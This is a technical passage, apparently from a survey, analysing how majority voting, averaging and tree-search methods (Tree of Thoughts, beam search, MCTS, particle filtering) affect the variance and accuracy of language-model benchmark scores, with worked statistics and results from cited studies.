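$$\frac{v}{N}\left(\frac{v-1}{N-1}-\frac{v}{N}\right)=-\frac{v(N-v)}{N^2(N-1)}=-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N-1}.$$

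Dividing by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ leaves

$$\hat\rho=-\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Any problem with eight attempts gives −0.143, whether one attempt was correct or seven, and whether the attempts were independent or strongly correlated. Suppose five of the eight are correct. After we pick one of those five, four of the remaining seven are correct, and 4/7 is less than 5/8. The same happens with any fixed set of attempts, because removing a correct one always lowers the share of correct ones among the rest.

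All the values in Nitarach's results fit this formula, which gives −0.500 for problems with 3 attempts, −0.250 for 5, −0.167 for 7, −0.143 for 8, −0.100 for 11 and −0.067 for 16. Nitarach treats the negative sign of all 19 estimates as evidence, but the formula can only give negative values.

A valid estimate of the correlation between attempts needs several separate sets of attempts at the same problem, to show how much the number of correct attempts varies between sets. With eight independent attempts, each with a 0.6 probability of being correct, that number has a standard deviation of 1.4, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would be 2.4. *When More Sampling Hurts* used separate sets of answers this way and found a correlation of almost zero for its small model. Nitarach may therefore be right that there was little correlation to remove, but the reason would be that the attempts are independent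 draws from the same probabilities.

### Voting compared with a single sample

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compare voting with taking a single answer. They collected 64 answers from each of six models to each of 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, at a temperature of 0.6. They then drew from these answers in 100 bootstrap trials and measured the standard deviation for one answer and for votes of 3, 8 and 16. For each model, the questions and settings stayed the same and only the number of votes changed.

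For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated standard deviation for an average of 16 independent answers, which is a quarter of that for one answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 3 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
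| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 14.1 | 9.1 |

Voting reduced the spread for every model and at every step. With sixteen votes, the spread shrank by a factor of 2.4 to 4.5. For five of the six models, though, averaging the same number of answers would have reduced it more. The exception was the DeepSeek 70B model, which started with the smallest spread. This fits the theory that voting beats averaging when the model usually gives the same answer and does worse when the vote is close.

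The figures in the table are probably standard deviations for individual questions, averaged over the 200, because they are too large to be standard deviations of a benchmark score. For independent answers to 200 questions, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed 3.5 points, and the smallest figure in the table is 14.3. The paper also reports an accuracy of 78.5 ± 2.1% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct at the same settings, and that spread is about the size expected for a score.

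If so, dividing a figure in the table by the square root of 200, or about 14, gives a lower limit for the spread of the whole score. For Llama-3.1-8B, this limit falls from 2.6 points with one answer to 1.0 with 16 votes. The real spread is higher if some questions vary much more than others, because the most variable questions contribute most to the score's variance. Voting leaves the noise concentrated in a few questions where the vote is close, so the score's spread may fall by a smaller factor than the table suggests.

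All the trials also draw on the same stored answers, so they include noise from token sampling but not from time limits, server load or a change of hardware. A pool of 64 answers often exaggerates the lead of the most common one, which makes votes on close questions look a little steadier than they would be with fresh samples.

Yang and colleagues describe the branching factor, a measure of how many next tokens are plausible on average at each step, as a strong predictor of how the spread differs between models. But the two DeepSeek models both have a branching factor of 1.23, and the smaller model's spread is nearly twice as large as the larger model's with one answer and nearly three times as large with 16 votes. A model can have few plausible next tokens at each step and still reach a wrong answer in one run and the right answer in the next.

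### Voting compared with an average of the same samples

Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, reran a complete voting system instead of redrawing stored answers. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with every position in the response blank and fills in tokens over many steps, in any order rather than left to right. The model answered 600 GSM8K problems ten times each, and they ran the whole procedure five times, changing only the seed.

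| Seed | Vote over ten samples | Average of the ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.42% | 70.03% |
| 1 | 77.21% | 69.65% |
| 2 | 77.06% | 70.57% |
| 3 | 76.38% | 70.02% |
| 4 | 77.20% | 69.92% |
| Mean | 77.05% | 70.04% |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 points | 0.33 points |

Voting raised the score by seven points, but the voted score varied slightly more from run to run than the average score of the same samples. Five seeds are too few to show that this difference in variation is real.

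Voting reduced the standard deviation from an estimated 1.0 points, for a run with one sample per problem, to 0.40. The baseline's standard deviation of 0.33 is for an average of ten answers per problem, which removes 90% of the variance of a single run. Multiplying 0.33 by the square root of ten gives the 1.0 estimate. A developer choosing between a one-sample system and a ten-vote system needs to compare 0.40 with 1.0, while an evaluator who wants the steadiest number from ten samples needs to compare it with 0.33.

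The voted score also varies slightly less than a real system's would. When answers tied, Helcig and Jaggi gave partial credit, such as half a point if one of two tied answers was right. A real system has to return one answer, and choosing it at random would add some noise.

Helcig and Jaggi designed self-repulsion to make the ten samples differ more. The model fills in the ten responses together, and in each one it avoids tokens already placed at the same position in the others, so the samples are no longer independent. The table gives five-seed results for ordinary voting and for self-repulsion at two step counts.

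| Method | Steps | Voted score | Standard deviation, vote | Standard deviation, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 128 | 77.05% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Self-repulsion | 128 | 79.11% | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Self-repulsion | 256 | 78.93% | 0.23 | 0.22 |

At 128 steps, self-repulsion scored higher than ordinary voting with every seed, by 2.1 points on average, but its voted score varied much more between seeds. One seed, which scored 80.93%, accounts for nearly three quarters of that variance. At 256 steps the spread was small again. Helcig and Jaggi treat these spreads as a description of their runs, not a test of significance, which is sensible with five seeds. The results do show that a change can raise the voted score without making it steadier.

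At temperature zero, ten ordinary samples would be identical, but self-repulsion's rule against repeating tokens makes the ten responses differ without any random draws. Voting on them scored 80.38% at 128 steps, compared with 70.17% for a single response at temperature zero. Without random draws, rounding differences are the main remaining source of run-to-run variation in the model's text. Helcig and Jaggi note that these differences can build up over the steps, and they compare methods within the same decoding run to avoid them.

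### When the samples already agree

Voting can change a result only when the samples disagree, and for strong models on some tests they rarely do. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Six were large models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and two were small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each model answered every question five times.

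On an official test of 77 questions, the large models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions, while the small models did so on only 22% and 38%. The next table shows results on a set of 1,037 questions. The single run comes from a separate experiment, and the "first of five" column is the baseline that Ku compares with the vote.

| Model | Separate single run | First of five | Vote of five | Same answer all five times |
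|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% |

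Ku did not repeat the five-vote procedure, so the study measures agreement and accuracy but not the spread between voted scores. The accuracies still limit the size of that spread. If answers are independent, a single-sample run at GPT-5's 97.3% accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points on the longer set, compared with at most 1.5 points at the smaller DeepSeek model's 58.7%. Voting can therefore remove little run-to-run noise from the large models' scores.

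The gain in accuracy from voting depends on which single run is the baseline. Voting raised GPT-5's score by 1.7 points over the first of its five responses, but by only 0.2 over its separate single run. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the voting score was also within 0.2 points of the separate run's score. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5's two single-response scores is larger than random sampling would usually produce on 1,037 questions, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way.

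Voting gains little here mainly because there are few errors to correct. Ku attributes the small gains to the large models typically repeating their wrong answers all five times, but that is only partly true of these results. The vote corrected 18 of the 28 errors in GPT-5's first responses on the longer set, so the model did not repeat those 18 errors every time. For the five strongest models together, the vote corrected 68 of about 142 wrong first responses.

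The small models gave inconsistent answers to the same question much more often, so voting changed many more of their results, in both directions. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, voting corrected 98 wrong first responses but replaced 58 correct ones with wrong answers.

On a short test, even a very accurate model's score can change from run to run. At 97.4% on the 77-question test, the standard deviation of a single-sample run can reach 1.8 points, or 1.4 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking got the perfect score in the paper's title in a single run. In the voting experiment, its first responses to the same 77 questions had two errors, and a vote over five responses still got one question wrong.

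## Is a steadier voted score a more accurate one?

Voting usually makes a system's score vary less when it answers the same questions again. That steadiness helps much less in predicting how the system will do on other questions. A vote can also be steady because the model keeps making the same mistake.

### Voting moves uncertainty from the run to the questions

Let $q_i$ be the chance that a voting system gets question i right, and let Q be the average of $q_i$ over all questions of this kind. Q is the system's expected maj@k. On a new question picked at random, the voted answer is right with probability Q, so its variance is Q(1−Q). For a score on N independent new questions,

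$$\operatorname{Var}(S_{\text{maj}})=\frac{Q(1-Q)}{N}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(q_i)+\text{mean of }q_i(1-q_i)\right).$$

The two terms on the right are question noise and run noise. More votes push most $q_i$ towards 0 or 1, which reduces run noise but increases question noise, because the questions differ more from one another. Their sum depends only on Q, no matter how repeatable each vote is.

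Nitarach's eight-vote contest system solved 78.6% of 50 problems on average, against a rough estimate of 69% for a single attempt. As a measure of performance on new problems, the single-attempt score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the voted score has a standard deviation of 5.8. A single-attempt run on 64 problems would be as precise as the voted run on 50. The voted score is slightly more precise only because 78.6% is further from 50% than 69% is. If voting had raised the score from 30% to 50%, the standard deviation would have risen from 6.5 to 7.1 points.

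Over the 21 runs that Nitarach lists, the system's score on the fixed set of problems had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, or 3.4 points. If every vote had been perfectly repeatable and the average had stayed at 78.6%, this run-to-run variation would have been zero, but the total standard deviation, which includes variation from the choice of problems, would still have been 5.8 points.

The earlier set of 50 easy, hard and undecided questions, with two possible answers each, shows how the noise shifts. The table gives standard deviations in points:

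| Method | Run noise | Question noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Five votes | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited votes | 3.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Average of five samples | 2.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Average of unlimited samples | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Averaging removes only the run noise, so it reduces the total noise to the 5.4 points that come from the questions. In this case, voting instead turns run noise into question noise, as setting the temperature to zero did in Miller's true-or-false example.

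### Steady and right, or steady and wrong

In the earlier example of 30 questions that a model gets right 30% of the time, 15 votes raised the score to 97% because the model never repeated a wrong answer. If its wrong answers to each question are instead all the same, 15 votes lower the score to 5%. Voting makes the score much steadier in both cases, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 8.4 points with a single sample to 3.3 in the first case and 4.0 in the second.

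Real models often repeat their mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 15 samples for each factual question that a model got wrong with greedy decoding. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more often the kind that voting can't remove.

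Such errors also recur when different people rerun the whole test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.0. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 28% of the questions tested were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. However, only 2.5 people ran each question on average, and Ding suspects that a few questions have a wrong answer key.

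GPT-4.1 was also steadier than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but not more accurate. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its majority answer, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1-mini. However, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some of this agreement depended on the order of the options, which rerunning the benchmark with the options in their usual order would not reveal. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the voted accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap. The majority picked the same option text under every order on only 35% of the questions.

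Independent samples can agree on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, ran five open-weight models four times per question, with 32 votes in each run. They used the other runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement seen in wrong votes, so for these models, independent draws from the same skewed probabilities are enough to explain a stable wrong vote. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 figures use Ding's data, in which prompts varied between people, so the remaining agreement may come from the prompts or from the model.

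### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times each at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single sample and a 64-sample vote. To guard against chance findings, Bahuguna developed hypotheses on 47 of the questions, registered them, and then confirmed them on the other 151.

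| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The average rose although most questions got worse, because the gains were larger than the losses. When a wrong answer is the most common, fewer than half the samples are right, so voting can lower the score on that question by at most 50 points. The largest losses were 47 and 46 points. With four options, the right answer can be the most common with little more than a quarter of the samples, so voting can raise the score by almost 75 points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

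Qwen's most common answer was wrong on 125 of the 198 questions. On 28 of those 125, at least three quarters of the samples gave the same wrong answer, so a new vote would almost certainly repeat it. Llama scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes its results weaker evidence. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, so voting probably does less harm on benchmarks where mistakes are more scattered.

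Right answers can lose the vote in mathematics contests too. According to an analysis by the organisers of the third AIMO contest, gpt-oss-120b finds the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of 50 problems. Nitarach's system, which used the same model, solved 39.3 on average. Nitarach attributes the gap between voted scores and 45.5 to right answers that were outvoted. Outvoting can explain only part of the gap, because 20 attempts will produce some right answers that eight attempts miss.

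### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects their mistakes. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare the same model in both modes. Two sizes of Qwen3 each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times per mode, at temperature 0.6. The study also included four other models, for a total of 74,944 answers.

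The table gives the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

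In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. The models also made fewer errors in that mode, so the two match rates in each comparison come from partly different questions. When Althoubi kept only questions with at least two errors in both modes, reasoning still raised the match rate in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The ten comparisons are not independent, since they involve only two models from one family.

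Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, where voting usually fails, from 37% to 14%. On those questions, voting still produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but the difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning makes voting less effective there. Overall, moving from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both groups.

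Althoubi says that agreement failed to identify the right answers in Bahuguna's study because the errors were concentrated. That can't be the main reason, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### Spotting an error and correcting it

Agreement among samples is some evidence of accuracy. In all twelve of Ding's combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more likely to be correct on questions with more agreement, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. In Bahuguna's results, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time when at least three quarters of the samples agreed, and about 30% of the time otherwise. Llama's majority answer was no more likely to be right when agreement was high.

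Even strong models make errors that a filter based on agreement misses. In Bahuguna's *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), such a filter accepted 90% of answers to financial questions, including 60% of all the wrong answers. More than three quarters of those wrong answers stayed the same across every rewording of the question. The paper identifies the models as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The filter would therefore have lowered the error rate from about 10% overall to about 7% among accepted answers.

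Giving more weight to the samples in which a model seems confident doesn't solve the problem either. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain one in 98.5% of cases.

A vote among several models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a large Llama model. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

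*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three uses of an agreement score: ranking right answers above wrong ones, deciding which answers to withhold, and replacing wrong answers with right ones. When a system replaces some of its answers, its accuracy changes by the share of questions it corrects minus the share it changes from right to wrong. Even a score that flags every error won't raise accuracy if every replacement is also wrong.

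Sethi observed nearly this extreme with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30 household tasks in a text simulation. At each step, the system gave the model three rewordings of the prompt and sampled a new answer if fewer than half of the responses matched the original one. Agreement was higher on successful tasks than on failed ones about 99% of the time. Yet the system completed the same 11 tasks as greedy decoding while using 4.6 times as many model calls.

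A larger study with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compared seven methods on 60 GSM8K problems and 60 household tasks, for 840 attempts. On GSM8K, greedy decoding made only four errors, and the three methods that could replace an answer never did. Even fixing all four errors would not have been a significant gain, because significance required six changes in the same direction. On the household tasks, a vote of up to four samples completed 56 tasks, including all 52 that greedy decoding completed. That suggests voting can correct errors, but a gain of four tasks is also too small to be significant.

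### Which score suits which purpose

For a deployed system that votes, maj@k is the right score, because users receive the voted answer. Ding therefore uses the correctness of the majority answer as the main outcome. On questions that a model usually gets right, voting improves both accuracy and repeatability. In Althoubi's experiments, voting made the answer wrong on at most 0.2% of these questions.

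Repeatability is also useful in itself. Users who ask the same question twice usually want the same answer, and a developer who changes a prompt can more easily see which answers changed because of it. But disagreement between single answers is a sign that the model is unsure, and a voting system hides this from users unless it reports how the vote was split.

The run noise of the voted score is the right measure of its uncertainty if only the questions in the benchmark matter. If the score is used to predict how the system will do on new questions, the right measure is the variance Q(1−Q)/N.

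To study the model and not the voting system, the average over samples is often more informative. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, where model A has a 60% chance on each question and model B has 61%:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | About 60% | About 61% | No clear difference, as the gap has a standard error of 7 points |
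| Average of very many answers | 60% | 61% | B is better |
| Vote over very many answers | 100% | 100% | No difference |

The vote gives the steadiest scores but hides the difference between the models. Those scores are right for someone who will use either model with a large vote, but not for someone who wants to know whether a change in training improved the model.

If software can check answers reliably, as with formal proofs, neither the voted score nor the average is the best guide to how many questions a model can solve. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, and scores the same on every run. But with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A solves every question, while B still solves only half.

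## How does tree search work, and where does chance enter it?

A majority vote compares only finished answers. If a sampled solution goes wrong in its first line, the system still generates the rest and counts its answer. Tree search checks partial solutions, drops the ones that look bad and uses the saved computation to continue the others.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) works. When GPT-4 wrote its solutions one equation at a time, about 60% had already failed after the first equation. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, a single sample solved 4%, a vote over 100 samples solved 9%, and tree search solved 74%. Voting is poorly suited to this puzzle because several different expressions can be correct, and they split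 the vote.

### The common loop

Most tree searches repeat the same few operations:

1. The language model proposes several next steps for a partial solution. A step can be a line of mathematics, a word in a crossword or a whole draft of a program.
2. An evaluator scores each new partial solution. It may be the same language model with a different prompt, a separately trained model or a set of software tests.
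3. The program keeps some partial solutions and drops the rest, which is called pruning.
4. The model continues from the ones that remain, until the solutions are complete or the budget runs out.
5. The program picks a final answer, either the one with the best score or the winner of a vote.

Numina's contest system pruned in this way but never branched. In a full tree search, one partial solution can have many continuations, so a chance event near the start can affect most of the finished answers.

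### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues used two classic search orders. The first, breadth-first search, works through the tree level by level. In the Game of 24 there are three levels, one for each equation. At each level, GPT-4 proposes next equations for every partial solution the program has kept, then rates whether each result can reach 24 as sure, maybe or impossible. The program keeps the best five. This solved 74% of the puzzles, compared with 45% when it kept only one.

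The temperature was 0.7, so both the proposals and the labels varied. Yao and colleagues therefore sampled the label three times for each candidate and combined the results. Like majority voting, this doesn't help if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time.

Ties are another source of chance. Three labels drawn three times can give only ten combinations, so any set of more than ten candidates includes a tie. If the tie is between fifth and sixth place, the program has to choose by something other than the score. If it keeps whichever candidate comes first in the list, the choice depends on the order in which the model happened to write its proposals.

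Depth-first search follows one promising branch as far as it can and backs up when the branch looks hopeless. Yao and colleagues used it for crosswords with five words across and five down. The model suggests words and rates its confidence in each, and the program fills in the most promising one. The evaluator then checks the remaining clues. If any looks impossible to fill, the program returns to the previous board. The search stops after 100 steps and returns the deepest board it reached, or the first one if several are equally deep. A run that needs 101 steps to find the solution therefore fails, even though it might have succeeded if the model had proposed words in a different order.

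This search solved 4 of 20 crosswords, and would have solved 7 if the program had always returned the best board it visited. The evaluator also rejected some correct boards because they contained rare words, such as "agend", which it classified as a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning therefore sometimes removed the right answer, but it helped on average. Without pruning, the search found the correct board for four crosswords, including three that the pruning version could not solve within 100 steps. But it returned only one of those four boards, and the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%.

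### Beam search with a reward model

A process reward model is trained to score the individual steps of a solution, for example by estimating the chance that a step will lead to the right answer. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* describes how beam search uses these scores. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the language model samples 16 first steps. The program keeps the four with the highest scores, and the language model samples four continuations of each, which makes 16 candidates again. This repeats until the solutions are complete or reach a depth limit.

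The reward model outputs a number directly, so the same text gets the same score every time, apart from the rounding differences described earlier. The selection rule is also fixed, so the only intended randomness is in the sampled steps, but selection can magnify it. If two steps score 0.81 and 0.80 and there is one place left, the first gets four continuations and the second gets none. When scores are this close, even rounding could change which step is kept.

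Hugging Face compared beam search with best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, beam search with a budget of 4 matched the accuracy of best-of-16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-256. The gains came on the medium and hard problems. On easier ones, beam search often did worse than best-of-N and sometimes worse than majority voting, especially with large budgets. Hugging Face also found that every surviving solution in a tree could descend from a single high-scoring step.

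### Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike beam search, which cannot return to a step it has dropped, Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and chooses again at each iteration which part to explore. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to language models under the name RAP. The language model both proposes actions and predicts the state that each action leads to. In a mathematics problem, an action is a subquestion and the new state includes its answer.

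An iteration has four phases. In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each state s the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here Q is the estimated future reward of the action, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to, and w sets how strongly the search favours less-explored actions. Suppose w is 1 and the program has visited a state ten times. One action has an estimated reward of 0.7 after seven visits, and another has 0.5 after three. Their totals are 1.27 and 1.38, so the program chooses the second, whose value is less certain.

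In the expansion phase, the model samples several new actions from the selected state. The simulation phase continues from there to the end of a solution. Back-propagation then uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

RAP samples its actions at a temperature of 0.8, and some of its rewards are also random. One reward is the model's confidence in a state, measured by having the model answer the subquestion several times and taking the share of the most common answer. With ten samples and a true share of 60%, the standard deviation is about 15 points. Other rewards are the probability of the action and task-specific measures of progress. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives the combined reward as $r_1^{\alpha}r_2^{1-\alpha}$, so a step with one score near zero gets a low reward even if the other is high.

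Hao and colleagues reduced the noise in the simulation phase by always taking the action with the highest reward. They also left the confidence reward out of this phase because it needs many samples. After the last iteration, the program can return the path with the highest Q values, the path from the iteration with the highest reward, or the path to the most visited leaf. Choosing the iteration with the highest reward often worked best, although it favours solutions whose reward was too high by luck. If only the final answer matters, the program can combine the answers from all the iterations. The rewards in early iterations determine which paths later iterations explore, so these answers are not independent votes.

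*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, introduced a version of tree search called AB-MCTS. Each node is a complete answer, such as a program, and the evaluator scores it by running tests. At each point the search can go wider, by having the model generate a new answer, or deeper, by having it improve an existing one.

AB-MCTS makes this choice by Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution over the score the option is likely to produce. It draws one random score from each distribution and takes the option with the higher draw. In one variant, the distribution is a beta distribution whose two parameters both start at 0.5. Each observed score r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. Suppose the first answer scored 0.5 and two improvements of it scored 0.75 each. The distribution for a new answer then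 has parameters 1 and 1, and the distribution for a further improvement has parameters 2 and 1. With these parameters, the search picks a new answer one time in three. Its path would therefore vary between runs even if the language model always gave the same reply to the same prompt.

On competitive programming problems, Misaki and colleagues scored candidate programs on public tests and graded the chosen one on hidden tests. Several programs can tie by passing every public test, and some of them may still fail the hidden tests. With GPT-4o and 128 calls per problem, AB-MCTS solved more problems than repeated sampling or Monte Carlo tree search with a fixed number of branches. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally until the budget passed 64 calls.

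### Particle methods

Particle methods keep a fixed number of partial solutions, called particles, and choose the survivors by lottery. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, use the following procedure. Each of N particles grows by one step, and a process reward model gives it a weight w. The program then draws N particles with replacement, choosing particle i each time with probability

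$$\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

Because particles are drawn with replacement, a particle can be copied several times or disappear. With four particles and weights of 2, 1, 0 and 0, each draw picks them with probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The best particle gets 2.4 copies on average, but it fills all four places 14% of the time and disappears 2% of the time.

Puri and colleagues chose a lottery because reward models' scores are sometimes wrong. Beam search treats the scores as exact, while the lottery gives a solution with a low score some chance to continue. With 64 solutions per question, their method raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500 to 59.6%, compared with 52.8% for a variant of beam search. For a stronger 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the accuracies were 87.0% and 85.4%, a difference of eight questions, which is small enough to be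 chance. On AIME 2024, their method led by one problem with the same Qwen model.

The random draw usually eliminates some particles even when all of them have the same weight. With 64 particles, one round leaves only about 41 different ones on average, and the others are copies. Further rounds reduce the number of different beginnings again.

*Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to agents. Each agent takes several steps on its own, then the program scores all of them and draws a new group by copying agents from the old one. An agent's chance of being copied can rise in proportion to its score or exponentially with it, or the program can copy only the best agent. When an agent reaches an invalid state, the program immediately replaces it with a copy of another, which can be chosen at random. In case the whole group has gone wrong, the program can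 also return to earlier states, whose scores it discounts more the older they are. On some tasks it stops as soon as any agent finds a solution.

On the Game of 24, Fleet of Agents solved 76 of 100 puzzles with GPT-4, and Tree of Thoughts solved 74. Potamitis and colleagues ran the GPT-4 experiments only once because of the cost, so a difference of two puzzles is weak evidence about which method is better. Fleet of Agents also cost less, $63 against $75, and that difference may matter more.

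The table shows where each method relies on chance. All of them also sample the steps or answers themselves.

| Method | Scores | Choice of what to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | Sampled from the language model | Fixed rule, apart from ties |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | Judgements by the language model | Fixed rule, with a limit on steps |
| Beam search | Same score for the same text | Fixed rule |
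| RAP | Partly sampled | Fixed formula |
| AB-MCTS | Usually repeatable, if based on tests | Random draw |
| Particle filtering | Same score for the same text | Random draw |
| Fleet of Agents | Depends on the task | Usually a random draw |

### Solutions with a shared beginning

Pruning with a good evaluator focuses the search on promising beginnings, which raises the chance of a right answer, especially on hard questions. But the surviving solutions then share a beginning, so if it is wrong, they all fail.

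A small example shows both effects. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model gets the first one right half the time. If it does, it finishes correctly 90% of the time; otherwise it never does. Wrong answers are all different, and the system breaks ties at random. It can generate up to six steps per question.

One option is to write three complete solutions and take a vote. Each is right with probability 0.45. The right answer appears at least twice 42.5% of the time, and so wins the vote. It appears exactly once 40.8% of the time, which leaves a three-way tie that it wins a third of the time. Overall, the vote is right 56% of the time.

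The other option is a tree, in which the model writes two first steps, the evaluator keeps one, and the model writes four continuations of it. A majority vote over the continuations' answers decides the final answer. If the kept step is right, the vote gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, so whether the final answer is right depends almost entirely on which step the evaluator keeps.

| Method | Chance of a right answer | Variance |
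|---|---|---|
| Three complete solutions and a vote | 0.56 | 0.246 |
| Tree, evaluator guesses | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Tree, evaluator is perfect | 0.75 | 0.189 |

With a perfect evaluator, the tree rarely fails unless both first steps are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. With a useless one, it does slightly worse than voting and is as noisy as a coin toss. The evaluator's choice matters only when exactly one of the two first steps is right. It has to pick the right step in about 63% of those cases for the tree to do as well as voting.

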